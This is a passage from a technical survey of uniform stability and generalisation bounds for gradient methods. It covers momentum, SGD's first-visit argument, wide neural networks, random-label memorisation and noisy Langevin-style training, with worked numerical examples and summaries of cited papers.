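for two positive constants c and c′. The number of steps before γ stops shrinking with the sample size is thus only of order ln n. For η = 1/β and a billion examples, the theorem's constants give γ ≥ G²/(3β) after about 1,020 steps. The conjectured bound would be 0.004·G²/β at that point, and plain descent's is 0.000002·G²/β.

This is a lower bound on γ, not on the generalisation gap. With a single weight, the largest gap over an interval of length L is on average of order GL/√n, and this bounds the gap wherever in the interval training stops. Nesterov's method moves the weight by at most ηGT(T + 1)/2 in T steps. For T of order ln n, the gap therefore still vanishes as the sample grows, although γ does not. The construction rules out using uniform stability to prove that Nesterov's method generalises on smooth convex losses in general. Attia and Koren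 left open whether some other method with the 1/T² rate has a stability constant that grows only polynomially.

Heavy ball can also fail when the curvature changes. On some convex losses it can cycle forever without approaching the minimum, even with settings that work well on quadratics.

### Constant momentum with short steps

Stochastic training with constant momentum behaves much better, according to Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*. They bound on-average model stability, the mean squared distance ε² between final weights when a fresh random example replaces one of the n. For stochastic heavy ball on nonnegative, convex, β-smooth losses,

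ε² ≤ [2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)]·(8eβη²/n)·Σ E R_S(w_t)

provided that

η ≤ (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ))

Setting θ = 0 gives the kind of bound that Lei and Ying proved for plain SGD. Momentum increases the distance ε by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−3/2) times a constant below 2. Nesterov's version with constant θ has a bound of the same order and a similar step limit.

The proof unrolls the momentum into a sum of past gradient differences whose coefficients are powers of θ, then expands the squared distance between the runs. The squared lengths of the past gradient differences increase this distance. The inner products between those gradient differences and the weight differences at the same step reduce it, and for a convex β-smooth loss each inner product is at least 1/β times the squared length. Both kinds of terms decay by a factor of θ per step, so for short enough steps the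 inner products always outweigh the squared lengths. The only terms left come from the steps that use the replaced example.

At θ = 0.9, if both methods use the same step size and have similar training losses along the way, the bound on ε with momentum is about 49 times that of plain SGD after one pass over the data, 26 times after ten and 13 times after a hundred. Most of the increase comes from momentum's longer effective step. If plain SGD takes steps ten times as long, so that each gradient has the same total weight in both methods, the ratios fall to 4.9, 2.6 and 1.3.

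Momentum sharply tightens the step-size limit, from 1/(3β) at θ = 0 to about 1/(400β) at θ = 0.9. If the step size is within the limit and the number of steps is at least of order n/(1 − θ), the expected excess risk is of order √(R*/n), where R* is the lowest possible population risk, or of order 1/n if R* is below 1/n. Plain SGD already achieves these rates, so the theory shows no statistical advantage for momentum.

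Lei and colleagues also measured the distance in experiments. They trained logistic regressions on eight public data sets of 2,000 to 581,012 examples, then changed one training example and trained again with the same settings and starting point. They did this 100 times for each configuration. The distance between the runs grew with the step size and with θ, which they varied from 0 to 0.99. These experiments change ordinary examples, so they test the average behaviour that the theorem describes and would be unlikely to find a worst case like Attia and Koren's. Some settings also exceed the theorem's step-size limit. For inputs of length 1, a step size of 0.01 at θ = 0.99 is about 100 times that limit.

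### Why the two results are compatible

The step limit already rules out the three-step pattern, which requires curvature 1/η. At θ = 0.9, Nesterov's version of the theorem allows curvature of at most about 1/(550η), so A_t always lies between 0.998 and 1.

For the classical schedule, where θ_t approaches 1, no fixed step size satisfies the limit for long. Lei and colleagues therefore prove a separate bound for any momentum values between 0 and 1 and any step size:

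ε² ≤ (8η·min{T, n}·T²/n)·(5 + 4βη + β²η²)·Σ E R_S(w_t)

This bound is polynomial in T. The proof bounds how far one run can move from its starting point, rather than comparing the two runs step by step. It then uses the fact that two runs with the same seed are identical until they visit the replaced example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n.

Lei and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound: they study stochastic training, and they average over samples instead of taking the worst one. The first reason seems to be the decisive one. If no gradient is longer than G, two runs can't be more than ηGT(T + 1) apart, so even the worst-case γ, averaged over the seed, is at most

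ηG²T²(T + 1)/n

In full-batch training, the replaced example contributes to every step with weight 1/n, and exponential growth turns this small perturbation into a large one. In SGD, the perturbation has full size when the example is sampled, and the factor 1/n comes from how rarely that happens, so there is no small perturbation to amplify. However, neither polynomial bound is of much practical use. With a constant step size, the last one is informative only while T is below about n^(1/3), or 100 steps for a million examples.

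Because ε is an average over samples and replacements, the bounds on it give no c_i for McDiarmid's inequality. For full-batch heavy ball with constant θ, however, we can reuse the cancellation without averaging. Assume that no gradient is longer than G, and halve the step limit. The gradients of the two runs then differ by a part that cancels as before and a part from the replaced example, which is at most 2G/n long. Adding up the second part over T steps gives, for every pair of neighbouring samples,

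γ ≤ 4G²ηT/((1 − θ)n) + 8G²η√T/((1 − θ)^(3/2)·n)

For T ≥ 4/(1 − θ), this is at most 8G²ηT/((1 − θ)n), the order that Chen and colleagues conjectured for heavy ball. So their conjecture holds, up to a constant factor, when the steps are this short.

In the hospital's logistic regression, β = 1/4, and θ = 0.9 allows η = 0.005. After 20 steps the weights have moved by at most 1, so they are in the ball of radius 1 and the loss has a range of 1. The bound gives γ ≤ 0.00097, and McDiarmid's inequality then limits the gap to 0.31 with 99% confidence. With momentum, each gradient's full weight is η/(1 − θ) = 0.05. For plain descent with 20 steps of size 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.076.

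### Strongly convex losses

Under strong convexity, the effect of a disturbance shrinks with each step of plain gradient descent, but accelerated methods can still be unstable. *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that, on some smooth strongly convex loss, a tiny difference between two starting points of Nesterov's method can grow at least like 1.02^K over 3K steps. A three-step pattern explains a similar rate. With β/μ = 25, the standard constant momentum θ = 2/3, and step size 1/β, two steps at curvature μ followed by one at curvature β multiply the difference by 1.024.

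For stochastic heavy ball, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues proved a bound on γ of order 1/n that doesn't grow with T, but only for small θ. With the hospital's penalty μ = 0.02 and a step size of 1/β, their condition requires θ below about 0.023.

In May 2026 Li and Daescu analyzed Nesterov's method with a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. They track the pair x = (difference in look-ahead points, difference in weights) and look for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx is positive and decreases at every step on shared data. V can decrease even while one of the two differences grows, so it replaces the D_t used for plain descent. The conditions on P form a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, so standard software can search for P.

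The method works when the curvature is constant, as on a quadratic. For general smooth strongly convex losses, P would have to make V fall for every curvature between μ and β, in any order. No P can do this with the standard step size and momentum once β/μ reaches 25, because the three-step pattern above multiplies the difference by 1.024 and so increases V.

The exponential growth matters only for runs that stop before they converge. Attia and Koren point out that, with a unique minimum, Nesterov's method gets close to it quickly from any starting point. On neighbouring samples, each run converges to the minimiser of its own training loss, and those two minimisers are at most 2G/(μn) apart. Once both runs have converged, γ is therefore at most about 2G²/(μn).

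## Neural networks and other non-convex losses

Momentum can make two runs diverge exponentially even on a convex loss. Plain gradient descent can do the same on a non-convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses because their outputs depend on products of weights from different layers, which makes the loss curve downwards in some directions.

### Exponential growth under a constant step size

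If we know only that the loss is β-smooth, a gradient step on shared data can multiply the distance between two runs by as much as 1 + ηβ. The full-batch recursion becomes

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηβ)·D_t + 2ηG/n

and adding up the steps gives

D_T ≤ (2G/(βn))·[(1 + ηβ)^T − 1]

Suppose the hospital trains a small network on its 10,000 records, with G = β = 1 and η = 0.1. After 10 steps the bound on the distance is 0.0003, compared with 0.0002 for a convex loss. After 50 steps it is 0.023, compared with 0.001. It passes 1 at step 90, when the convex bound is 0.0018. With a million records, the network's bound passes 1 at step 138, so a hundred times as much data allows 48 more steps before that happens.

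This growth can occur with a single weight that starts at 0, on top of a hill where the loss is −w²/2 + zw and z is +1 or −1. Further out, the loss curves upwards and forms a valley on each side. With 10,001 examples and one more +1 than −1, the weight moves left. Changing one +1 to −1 makes it move right. Until the two runs reach their valleys, the distance between them follows the formula exactly, and by step 90 they are about 1 apart.

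Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for full-batch descent on non-convex losses. They did prove one for SGD, because SGD usually takes many steps before it first draws the replaced example, and until then the runs on the original and modified datasets are identical.

### The first visit

Suppose SGD draws its examples with replacement and takes steps of at most c/t at step t, for some constant c. Pick a step t_0. The chance that SGD has drawn the replaced example by then is at most t_0/n. If it has, we give up on that seed and use the fact that two losses can't differ by more than M. If it hasn't, the runs are still together at step t_0, and we follow them from there. So

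γ ≤ M·t_0/n + G·E[D_T | no visit by step t_0]

After step t_0, each step uses a shared example with probability 1 − 1/n and multiplies the distance by at most 1 + βc/t. With probability 1/n it uses the replaced example and adds at most 2cG/t. On average, then, step t adds at most 2cG/(tn), and the later steps magnify this by at most

(1 + βc/(t+1))·…·(1 + βc/T) ≤ exp(βc·[1/(t+1) + … + 1/T]) ≤ (T/t)^{βc}

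Because the steps shrink like 1/t, the exponential has turned into a power. Adding up the contributions of all steps after t_0 gives

E[D_T | no visit by step t_0] ≤ (2G/(βn))·(T/t_0)^{βc}

A later t_0 raises the chance of an early visit but leaves less time for the runs to separate. The sum of the two terms is smallest at

t_0 = (2cG²/M)^{1/(βc+1)}·T^{βc/(βc+1)}

where it equals (1 + 1/(βc))·M·t_0/n. For M = 1 this is the theorem that Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016, except that they have n − 1 in place of n:

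γ ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1))·(2cG²)^{1/(βc+1)}·T^{βc/(βc+1)}

The stability constant grows like T^{1−1/(βc+1)}/n, more slowly than T/n. It goes to zero if the number of steps grows more slowly than n^{1+1/(βc)}, so training can make more than one pass over the data.

The table shows the bound for ten passes over 10,000 records, with G = M = 1 and β = 10. The last column gives the bound for a convex loss with the same steps.

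| c | βc | Best t_0 | γ, non-convex | T must grow more slowly than | γ, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.003 | n³ | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 141 | 0.028 | n² | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,587 | 0.24 | n^1.5 | 0.0005 |

At c = 1 the non-convex bound is 4.1, which is vacuous. Even there the total step length is only about 12.

The first-visit argument depends on shrinking steps. With a constant step, the best choice of t_0 lies just before the end of training, and the argument gives little more than γ ≤ MT/n, which holds for any method that draws T examples. For G = M = β = 1 and η = 0.1, the argument improves on that bound by only about 9/n.

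Hardt and colleagues point out that several common training practices tighten the theorem's bound. Weight decay of strength μ lowers the expansion factor to 1 + η(β − μ), so β − μ replaces β in the exponent. In the last row of the table, μ = 5 would reduce γ from 0.24 to 0.04, but a penalty half as strong as the largest curvature is very heavy. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, reduces the replaced example's effect on the update. Gradient clipping enforces the limit G directly.

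### What happens to a fixed seed

The first-visit argument averages over seeds. Once we fix the seed, SGD draws some record first, and two runs whose datasets differ in that record can diverge from the first step.

Suppose SGD makes one reshuffled pass over the hospital's 10,000 records with c = 0.1 and β = 10. Replacing the record visited at step s moves the parameters of the two runs at most 2cG/s apart at that step, and the remaining steps multiply this distance by at most T/s. The loss therefore changes by at most the smaller of 2,000/s² and 1. This bound is 1, the full range of the loss, for each of the first 44 records, and falls to 0.00002 for the last.

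McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound if there is even one such record. Replacing that record may change the gap by 2, and a single c_i = 2 gives a deviation of 3.03 at 99% confidence. Including all the records raises the deviation to about 23. Averaging the loss over seeds first, as we did for convex losses, reduces γ to 0.009, but the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound is still 2.7. For βc = 1 the bound stays near 2.7 at every sample size, and it shrinks with n only if βc is below 1. Hardt and colleagues left high-probability bounds as an open problem in 2016 for this reason.

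The mean-square bound does better. For the loss averaged over seeds, Chebyshev's inequality limits the gap to 0.38 with 99% confidence. For a fixed seed, the bound uses the root mean square of the 10,000 sensitivities, which is 0.077, and is vacuous at 3.1. But only about √n records are highly sensitive, so this bound falls as n^(−1/4), to 0.98 at a million records and 0.31 at a hundred million.

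Short runs have a much simpler guarantee. A run of T steps with a fixed seed reads at most T records, and the others are as good as fresh data. From this Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, derive a bound on the gap of

MT/n + M·sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any loss with range M. For 1,000 steps on 10,000 records and δ = 1%, that is 0.116, with no condition on smoothness or step size. It becomes vacuous after one pass.

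### Pairs of networks trained in 2016

Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance between the weights of two networks trained on samples that differ in one example. They removed a random example from the training set, used the rest as S, and formed S′ by replacing a random element of S with the removed example. Then they trained a network on each sample, using the same random seed. They recorded the distance for each layer every 100 updates, and the training and test errors once per pass over the data.

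| Data | Network | Training set-up |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer | Batches of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling | Constant steps, no regularisation or data augmentation |
| ImageNet (photographs) | AlexNet | Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation in most runs |
| Penn Treebank (929,000 training words) | Two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network, with 200 units per layer | Batches of 20, no dropout |

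The distance grew more slowly than linearly with training time, even with a constant step size, for which the theory allows exponential growth. It also tended to move with the generalisation gap, although a large distance doesn't imply a large gap. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, model size mattered much less than step size.

One experiment tested the first-visit idea directly. The weights of the AlexNet runs separated considerably more when the changed example came at the start of each pass than when it came at the end.

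These networks are small or old by current standards, and random replacements don't test the worst case, so the measurements can show that the exponential bound is pessimistic for ordinary data but can't put a limit on γ. The effect of timing has since become a subject in data attribution, the study of how much each training example contributed to a model. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Hara and colleagues studied the effect of removing an example from a single SGD step instead of from the whole data set. Wang and colleagues later formalised this for a given run and stressed that the same example can have different effects at different points in training.

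### The objection from random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals, 2017) showed that a network with more weights than training examples can memorise arbitrary labels, even pure noise. Yet the same training procedure usually generalises on real data. Litman and Guo recount both findings in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026).

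Networks that can memorise random labels are a serious problem for uniform stability. Suppose there are ten classes, every label is assigned at random, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for every wrong answer. A network that memorises the training set has a training loss of 0 but is wrong on 90% of new examples, so its expected gap is at least 0.9. The expected gap is at most γ for every distribution, so γ is also at least 0.9. Because γ is a worst case over all samples and depends only on the training procedure and the loss, it has the same value when the labels are correct. Any bound based on γ alone is therefore at least 0.9, even for a network that generalises well.

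The argument assumes that the same procedure, with the same number of steps, can fit both kinds of labels. It is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which also implies a limit on memorisation. With G = M = 1, c = 0.1 and β = 10, the bound on γ reaches 0.9 only after about n² steps, so no network can memorise 10,000 random labels in fewer than about 10,000 passes with these steps. Networks do memorise random labels in practice, so the theorem cannot usefully cover the training that people actually use.

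An explanation of why networks generalise on true labels has to include a factor that differs between the two cases. The replies to the objection add different factors.

### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, average over the data instead of taking the worst sample. Their constant is the expected change in loss, at a fresh example, when that example replaces one in the sample, and it bounds the expected gap. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a single pass with steps c/t, they prove a bound of

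((1 + 1/(cκ))/n)·(2cG²)^{1/(1+cκ)}·(T·E R(w_T))^{cκ/(1+cκ)}

The 2016 theorem has almost the same form, but with β in place of κ and T in place of T · E R(w_T), where E R(w_T) is the model's expected population risk.

Up to logarithmic factors, κ is at most β. It can be much smaller if the loss has little curvature at the starting point (averaged over the data), the gradients have little noise, the starting risk is close to the best possible, and the curvature changes slowly between nearby weights. Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest screening several starting points, such as models pre-trained on other tasks, then choosing one with low risk and low curvature.

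The bound has a factor that grows with the risk, so it is smaller for true labels than for random ones. If cκ = 1 and the risk is 0.01 for true labels and 0.9 for random ones, it is about nine times smaller. But the risk is also what we want to bound, so this version can't guarantee by itself that a model's risk is small. Another version uses the training loss instead and gives a gap of order 1/n when that loss vanishes after a full pass. The theorem also covers random labels, but a network that has memorised them can't have a gap of order 1/n. The theorem therefore implies that no run within its conditions memorises random labels.

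Kuzborskij and Lampert compared the two bounds on MNIST, using a convolutional network with about 18,000 weights. Their bound was roughly ten times tighter than the worst-case bound, and tighter still when training started from a partly trained network. They estimated G and β from the largest values during training, about 79 and 1,692, and set c = 0.001. With these constants, the 2016 formula gives about 0.07 for one pass of single-example steps over 60,000 images. The step sizes in that pass sum to only about 0.012, so the weights hardly move.

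The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because it requires c to be at most 1/(4·(2β ln T)²), which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for β = 1,692 and T = 10,000. The comparison therefore evaluates a formula at a step size millions of times larger than the proof allows. The theorem also applies only to the expected gap.

### Networks that are nearly convex along the path

The factor 1 + ηβ assumes that the loss curves downwards as sharply as it curves upwards. Suppose instead that the curvature of the training loss is at most β and never falls below −ε in the region where the runs move. For η ≤ 1/β, a full-batch step then expands distances by at most 1 + ηε, and the recursion gives

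D_T ≤ (2G/(εn))·(e^{ηεT} − 1)

This bound is 1.72 times the convex one if ηεT = 1 and 29 times if ηεT = 5, so a little negative curvature barely loosens it until ηT reaches about 1/ε. If the bound ε on negative curvature holds for every pair of neighbouring samples, McDiarmid's inequality applies as in the convex case.

Wide networks can have a small ε. Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units,

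f(x) = m^(−α)·Σ a_k·φ(⟨w_k, x⟩)

where the signs a_k are fixed, φ is a smooth activation function and α lies between 1/2 and 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the matrix of second derivatives has two parts. One is the gradient of f times its own transpose, which never contributes negative curvature. The other is the prediction error times the second derivatives of f, and these are at most of order m^(−α). If the error, ‖x‖ and φ″ are all at most 1, then ε ≤ m^(−α). With 10,000 hidden units and α = 1/2, ε is 0.01, and ηT can reach 100 before the growth matters.

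Wang, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, turn this into a theorem for full-batch descent. The gradient differences between the two runs nearly satisfy the inequality that made updates non-expansive for convex losses. If the network is wide enough and η ≤ 1/(2β), the expected gap after T steps is at most

(4eηβ/n)·(1 + eηβT/n)·Σ E R_S(w_t)

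where the sum runs over the training losses along the path. This sum responds to the labels. With ηβ = 1/2, 1,000 steps and 10,000 examples, training losses that add up to 20 give a bound of 0.012. If the loss stays around 0.5 because the labels are noise and the network fits them slowly, the bound is 0.31.

The required width depends on α. For α = 1/2 it is at least of order (ηT)³, or a million hidden units for ηT = 100, ignoring constants. That is more than the calculation above suggests, partly because the proof has to bound the curvature at points between the two runs, which neither run visits. For α = 1, a width of order ηT is enough, but each unit then has less influence on the output.

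To get from the gap to the risk on new data, Wang and colleagues assume that some good model has weights of length at most m^(1/2−ν), for some ν between 0 and 1. They then prove an excess risk of order 1/√n under conditions on α and ν. For α = 1/2 they need ν ≥ 1/2, which means the good model's weights must have length at most 1, however wide the network. If the best model has zero risk, the rate improves to 1/n. They prove similar results for three-layer networks with both hidden layers trained. There the training loss may not fall at every step, and they show by induction over the steps that the near-convexity persists.

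These results exclude much of modern practice. The activation must be smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid, which rules out the common ReLU, max(0, x). The last layer must stay fixed, and the step size must be small compared with 1/β. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) note in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* that people often train networks with steps larger than the classical threshold 2/β, beyond which runs can move apart even where the loss curves upward.

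Their warm-up example shows why such training doesn't diverge. The loss is e^(−x)·y², with two weights x and y. With η = 2 and a start at x = 0 and y = 0.01, each step at first multiplies y by about −3. But a large y pushes x upwards, which flattens the loss, and after five steps the curvature is below the threshold. If a second run starts at y = 0.011, the difference in y between the runs grows from 0.001 to about 0.41 in six steps, then shrinks by about 14% per step. A bound that applies the largest expansion factor at every step would not account for this shrinkage.

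### The effect of a replacement in one particular run

Litman and Guo's May 2026 paper analyzes training along the path it actually takes, without relying on global constants such as G and β. It studies gradient flow, the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and tracks the network's predictions instead of its weights.

At the start of training, let g_S list the slope of the training loss in each output of the network on the training examples. Litman and Guo show that training moves the test predictions by −P_S·g_S, where the transfer matrix P_S summarises how steps on the training examples affected the test outputs along the whole path. For two neighbouring samples that differ in example i, with the same starting weights, the test predictions then differ by exactly

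−P_S^(i)·d_i − (P_S − P_{S′})·g_{S′}

Here d_i is the change in the starting slope of the replaced example, and P_S^(i) is the part of the transfer matrix that acts on that example. The first term is the direct effect of the replacement and has a factor of 1/n, like the injected push in the growth recursion. The second term is the effect of the changed path, because the replacement also alters how the network responds to all the other examples.

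If a very wide network's tangent kernel stays fixed during training, changing only an example's label under squared loss does not change the transfer matrix. The second term is then zero, so the replacement has only its direct effect. In ordinary networks, non-convexity enters through the second term, and the formula does not guarantee that this term is small.

Multiplying the length of this difference by the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the predictions gives a stability bound for that pair of samples. The bound can differ between true and random labels, because the transfer matrix depends on the particular run and data. But we can only compute it after training, and computing the second term exactly requires training on the second sample too. A bound for one pair also doesn't give us a c_i for McDiarmid's inequality.

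Litman and Guo also derive an estimate of the population risk that needs only one training run. They compute how the loss on each example would change if training gave that example slightly less weight, average the result over the sample, and add the training loss. The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it can fail badly when removing an example altogether would lead training to a different basin of the loss.

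Litman and Guo apply the same idea to a single step, scoring an update by its effect on each example in the batch when the update is computed from only the other examples. For a batch of b examples, this gives the rule that a weight should change only if its squared average gradient exceeds the variance of its gradients across the batch divided by b − 1. They add the rule to Adam, a widely used optimiser, which requires storing one extra number per weight. In their experiments, this gives a fivefold speedup in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

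### Two valleys and a stability constant that never shrinks

Park and colleagues give a one-weight example in which uniform stability fails completely although the model generalises. The weight lies between 0 and 4 and starts at a uniformly random point. Each example z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the losses are

ℓ(w, 1) = (w − 1)²

ℓ(w, 0) = min{(w − 1)², 1/2 + (w − 3)²/2}

The loss for z = 0 has two strongly convex pieces, with minima at w = 1 and w = 3, that meet at w = 2. The step size is 1/3.

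Suppose the sample consists entirely of zeros. SGD converges to 1 if it starts at or below 2, and to 3 if it starts above 2. Now replace one zero with a one. The first time SGD draws that example, the step moves any weight above 2 to a point at or below 2. The weight stays in the left valley from then on, so SGD converges to 1 from every starting point.

At z = 1 the loss is 4 for w = 3 and 0 for w = 1. Half of the starting points lie above 2, so in the long run the average losses for the two samples differ by 2, whatever n is. The stability constant γ approaches 2 quickly. When SGD samples with replacement, the probability that it has drawn the changed example after one pass is about 63%, which already makes γ about 1.26.

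But a sample of all zeros has probability 2^(−n). Any other sample contains a one, and long training on it ends at w = 1, where both losses are zero and there is no gap. On the sample of all zeros, a run that ends at w = 3 has a training loss of 1/2 and a population risk of 2.25. The expected gap after long training is therefore 0.875·2^(−n). For 100 examples this is less than 10⁻³⁰, while γ is still at least 2.

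To prove generalisation in cases like this, Park and colleagues avoid stability and use the fact that SGD forgets. Within one strongly convex piece of the example, a step leaves at most two thirds of the distance between two starting points. For n = 10,000, the last 33 draws determine the final weight to within 0.00001, once we know which piece the run occupied at each of those steps. With P pieces, there are at most (nP)^33 such histories. Each history involves at most 33 examples, so the remaining 9,967 act as fresh data for it, and a bound over all histories at once costs only the logarithm of their number. In general, the gap is with high probability of order

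sqrt(ln n·ln(nP)/n)

for any sufficiently long run, with constant steps and no early stopping. An extra term appears if the pieces only approximate the loss.

The bound is useful when P is moderate, and Park and colleagues apply it to K-means clustering and multi-class support vector machines. They also show that strongly convex pieces can approximate any smooth non-convex loss, but the number of pieces needed for a general loss grows exponentially with the number of weights d. The bound on the gap then grows like √d, so it is vacuous for a network with more weights than training examples.

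## Gradient descent with added noise

On the one-weight hill from the previous section, replacing one of 10,001 examples can send gradient descent into the other valley. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) call this "fence-sitting" in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* and show that adding random noise fixes it.

Suppose η = 0.1 and each step also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. A majority of one pushes the weight by only 0.00001 per step, so the noise determines which way the run goes. It goes left with probability 50.18% if the +1s have the majority and 49.82% if the −1s do. Two runs may still end far apart, but replacing one example barely changes the probability of either outcome. For a randomised algorithm, γ measures the change in average loss, so it stays small when these probabilities barely change.

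### Adding up divergences

Noisy full-batch descent takes the steps

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇R_S(w_t) + ξ_t

where ξ_t is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. We measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over draws from P, where p and q are the densities. It is zero when P and Q are equal. For two Gaussians with the same σ and means a distance Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²).

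Take two neighbouring samples and suppose both runs are at the same weights. Their next steps have Gaussian distributions whose means differ by at most 2ηG/n, so the divergence between them is at most 2η²G²/(n²σ²). By the chain rule, the divergence between the distributions of two whole paths is the sum, over the steps, of the average divergence between next steps that start from the same past. The final weights are part of the path, and ignoring the rest can't increase the divergence. After T steps it is therefore at most

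2η²G²T/(n²σ²)

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. That distance is at most √(KL/2), or ηG√T/(nσ). The average of a loss with range M changes by at most M times as much, so

γ ≤ MηG√T/(nσ)

A loss with a constant gradient shows that the bound's constant is nearly tight. T steps move the means of the two runs 2ηGT/n apart, while the noise builds up to a standard deviation of σ√T. When the total variation distance is small, its exact value is about 0.8 times the bound. The bound grows like √T because the replaced example's effect grows like T and the noise that hides it grows like √T.

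The proof does not assume convexity or smoothness, because it never compares gradients at two different points. It requires only the limit G, which gradient clipping can enforce. The evaluation loss can differ from the training loss and need not be continuous, so the bound also covers the 0–1 error.

For the hospital's small network, with G = M = 1, η = 0.1 and 10,000 records, the noise-free bound on the distance between two runs passes 1 at step 90. With σ = 0.01, the bound on γ is 0.0095 at that step and reaches 1 only after a million steps.

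McDiarmid's inequality and the log-free bound apply to the loss averaged over the noise, as they did to the loss averaged over the seed of SGD. Fixing the noise in advance, as we fixed the order of the examples in SGD, has no benefit here, because the noise cancels when we subtract one run from another that shares every noise draw. The distance between the two runs therefore follows the same recursion as without noise.

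### What the noise costs

Noisy gradient descent never settles at the minimum of a valley with curvature a. In the long run, the variance v of the weight satisfies v = (1 − ηa)²v + σ², so v is about σ²/(2ηa) for short steps. Each weight then raises the average loss above its minimum by (a/2)v, or about σ²/(4η). Curvature affects only how long this excess takes to build up.

The table shows the hospital's network after 100 steps, with δ = 1%. The last column gives the network size, in weights, at which the noise adds 0.1 to the training loss, assuming the loss curves upward in every direction.

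| Noise σ | Bound on γ | Average gap over the noise, McDiarmid | Average gap over the noise, mean-square bound with Chebyshev | Weights for an extra loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 30 | 4.0 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.42 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 4 |

The number of weights d, which does not appear in the stability bound, returns through this cost. If we accept an extra loss of c and choose σ accordingly, the bound becomes

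γ ≤ (MG/(2n))·√(dηT/c)

For a million weights, c = 0.1 and ηT = 10, this is 0.5 with 10,000 examples and 0.005 with a million examples. It may be smaller for neural networks, since flat directions add nothing to it.

### Langevin dynamics

If we write the noise variance as σ² = 2ητ, noisy gradient descent becomes a step-by-step version of Langevin dynamics, a model from physics of a particle in a fluid at temperature τ. (Most papers use the inverse temperature 1/τ.) The stability bound is then

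γ ≤ (MG/n)·√(ηT/(2τ))

and each curved direction costs τ/2 in training loss.

Mou and colleagues proved this bound, with the same constant, for the continuous-time version by tracking the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A gradient step on shared data can increase the distance between two weight vectors by a factor of 1 + ηβ, but applying the same map to two distributions never increases the Hellinger distance between them.

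Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses one random example per step, so the replaced example has its full effect on a step with probability 1/n. Divergence grows with the square of the shift in the update, so a full shift with probability 1/n contributes n times as much divergence as a shift of 1/n at every step. A direct calculation therefore gives γ of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. Mou and colleagues recovered the rate 1/n by noting that noise makes the distributions of the possible updates overlap, so the replaced example accounts for only about 1/n of the probability density at any point. This requires σ to be at least about 3.4ηG. For larger steps, they use the probability that SGLD has drawn the replaced example at all, much like the first-visit argument for plain SGD.

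Because the chain rule averages over the training path, the bound can use the squared difference between the two gradients on that path instead of its worst-case value. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (Wei and Khardon, 2025) describes two such results for SGLD. One sums squared gradient norms, and a later one, which was tighter in practice, sums squared differences between gradients. Bounds like these can distinguish true labels from random ones, but they average over samples and so give no c_i for McDiarmid's inequality.

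### Bounds that stop growing with time

Noise can also erase the effect of early steps. Suppose we project the weights onto a ball of diameter D after each step. From any two points in the ball, the next-step means are at most D + 2ηG apart, so the two next-step distributions overlap by at least some fraction p. If V_t is the total variation distance between the two runs' distributions, then

V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − p)·V_t + ηG/(nσ)

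and therefore γ ≤ MηG/(nσp), however long training lasts. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, use a refined form of this idea to show that the privacy loss of projected, clipped SGD levels off exponentially fast, without convexity or smoothness.

The bound is useful only when the noise in a single step is comparable to the size of the ball, because otherwise the overlap p is too small. For the hospital's network in a ball of radius 1, the bound is 0.00004 at σ = 1 and 0.0007 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.1, p is about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ and the bound is useless.

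Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, replace the ball with weight decay of strength μ. They pair the two runs so that one receives the mirror image of the other's noise along the line between them, which tends to make them meet. For batches of m examples, the expected gap is at most a constant times

min{ηT, C·n/(n − m)}·(m/n + √(ηd))

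The constants can be exponential in 1/τ. One of them is exp(2G²(β − μ)/(τμ²)), which exceeds 10⁷⁸ for G = β = τ = 1 and μ = 0.1. They become moderate only when the penalty is strong enough to make the whole objective convex. The bound reaches the rate 1/n only with steps as short as 1/(n²d). For full batches (m = n), it grows with time again.

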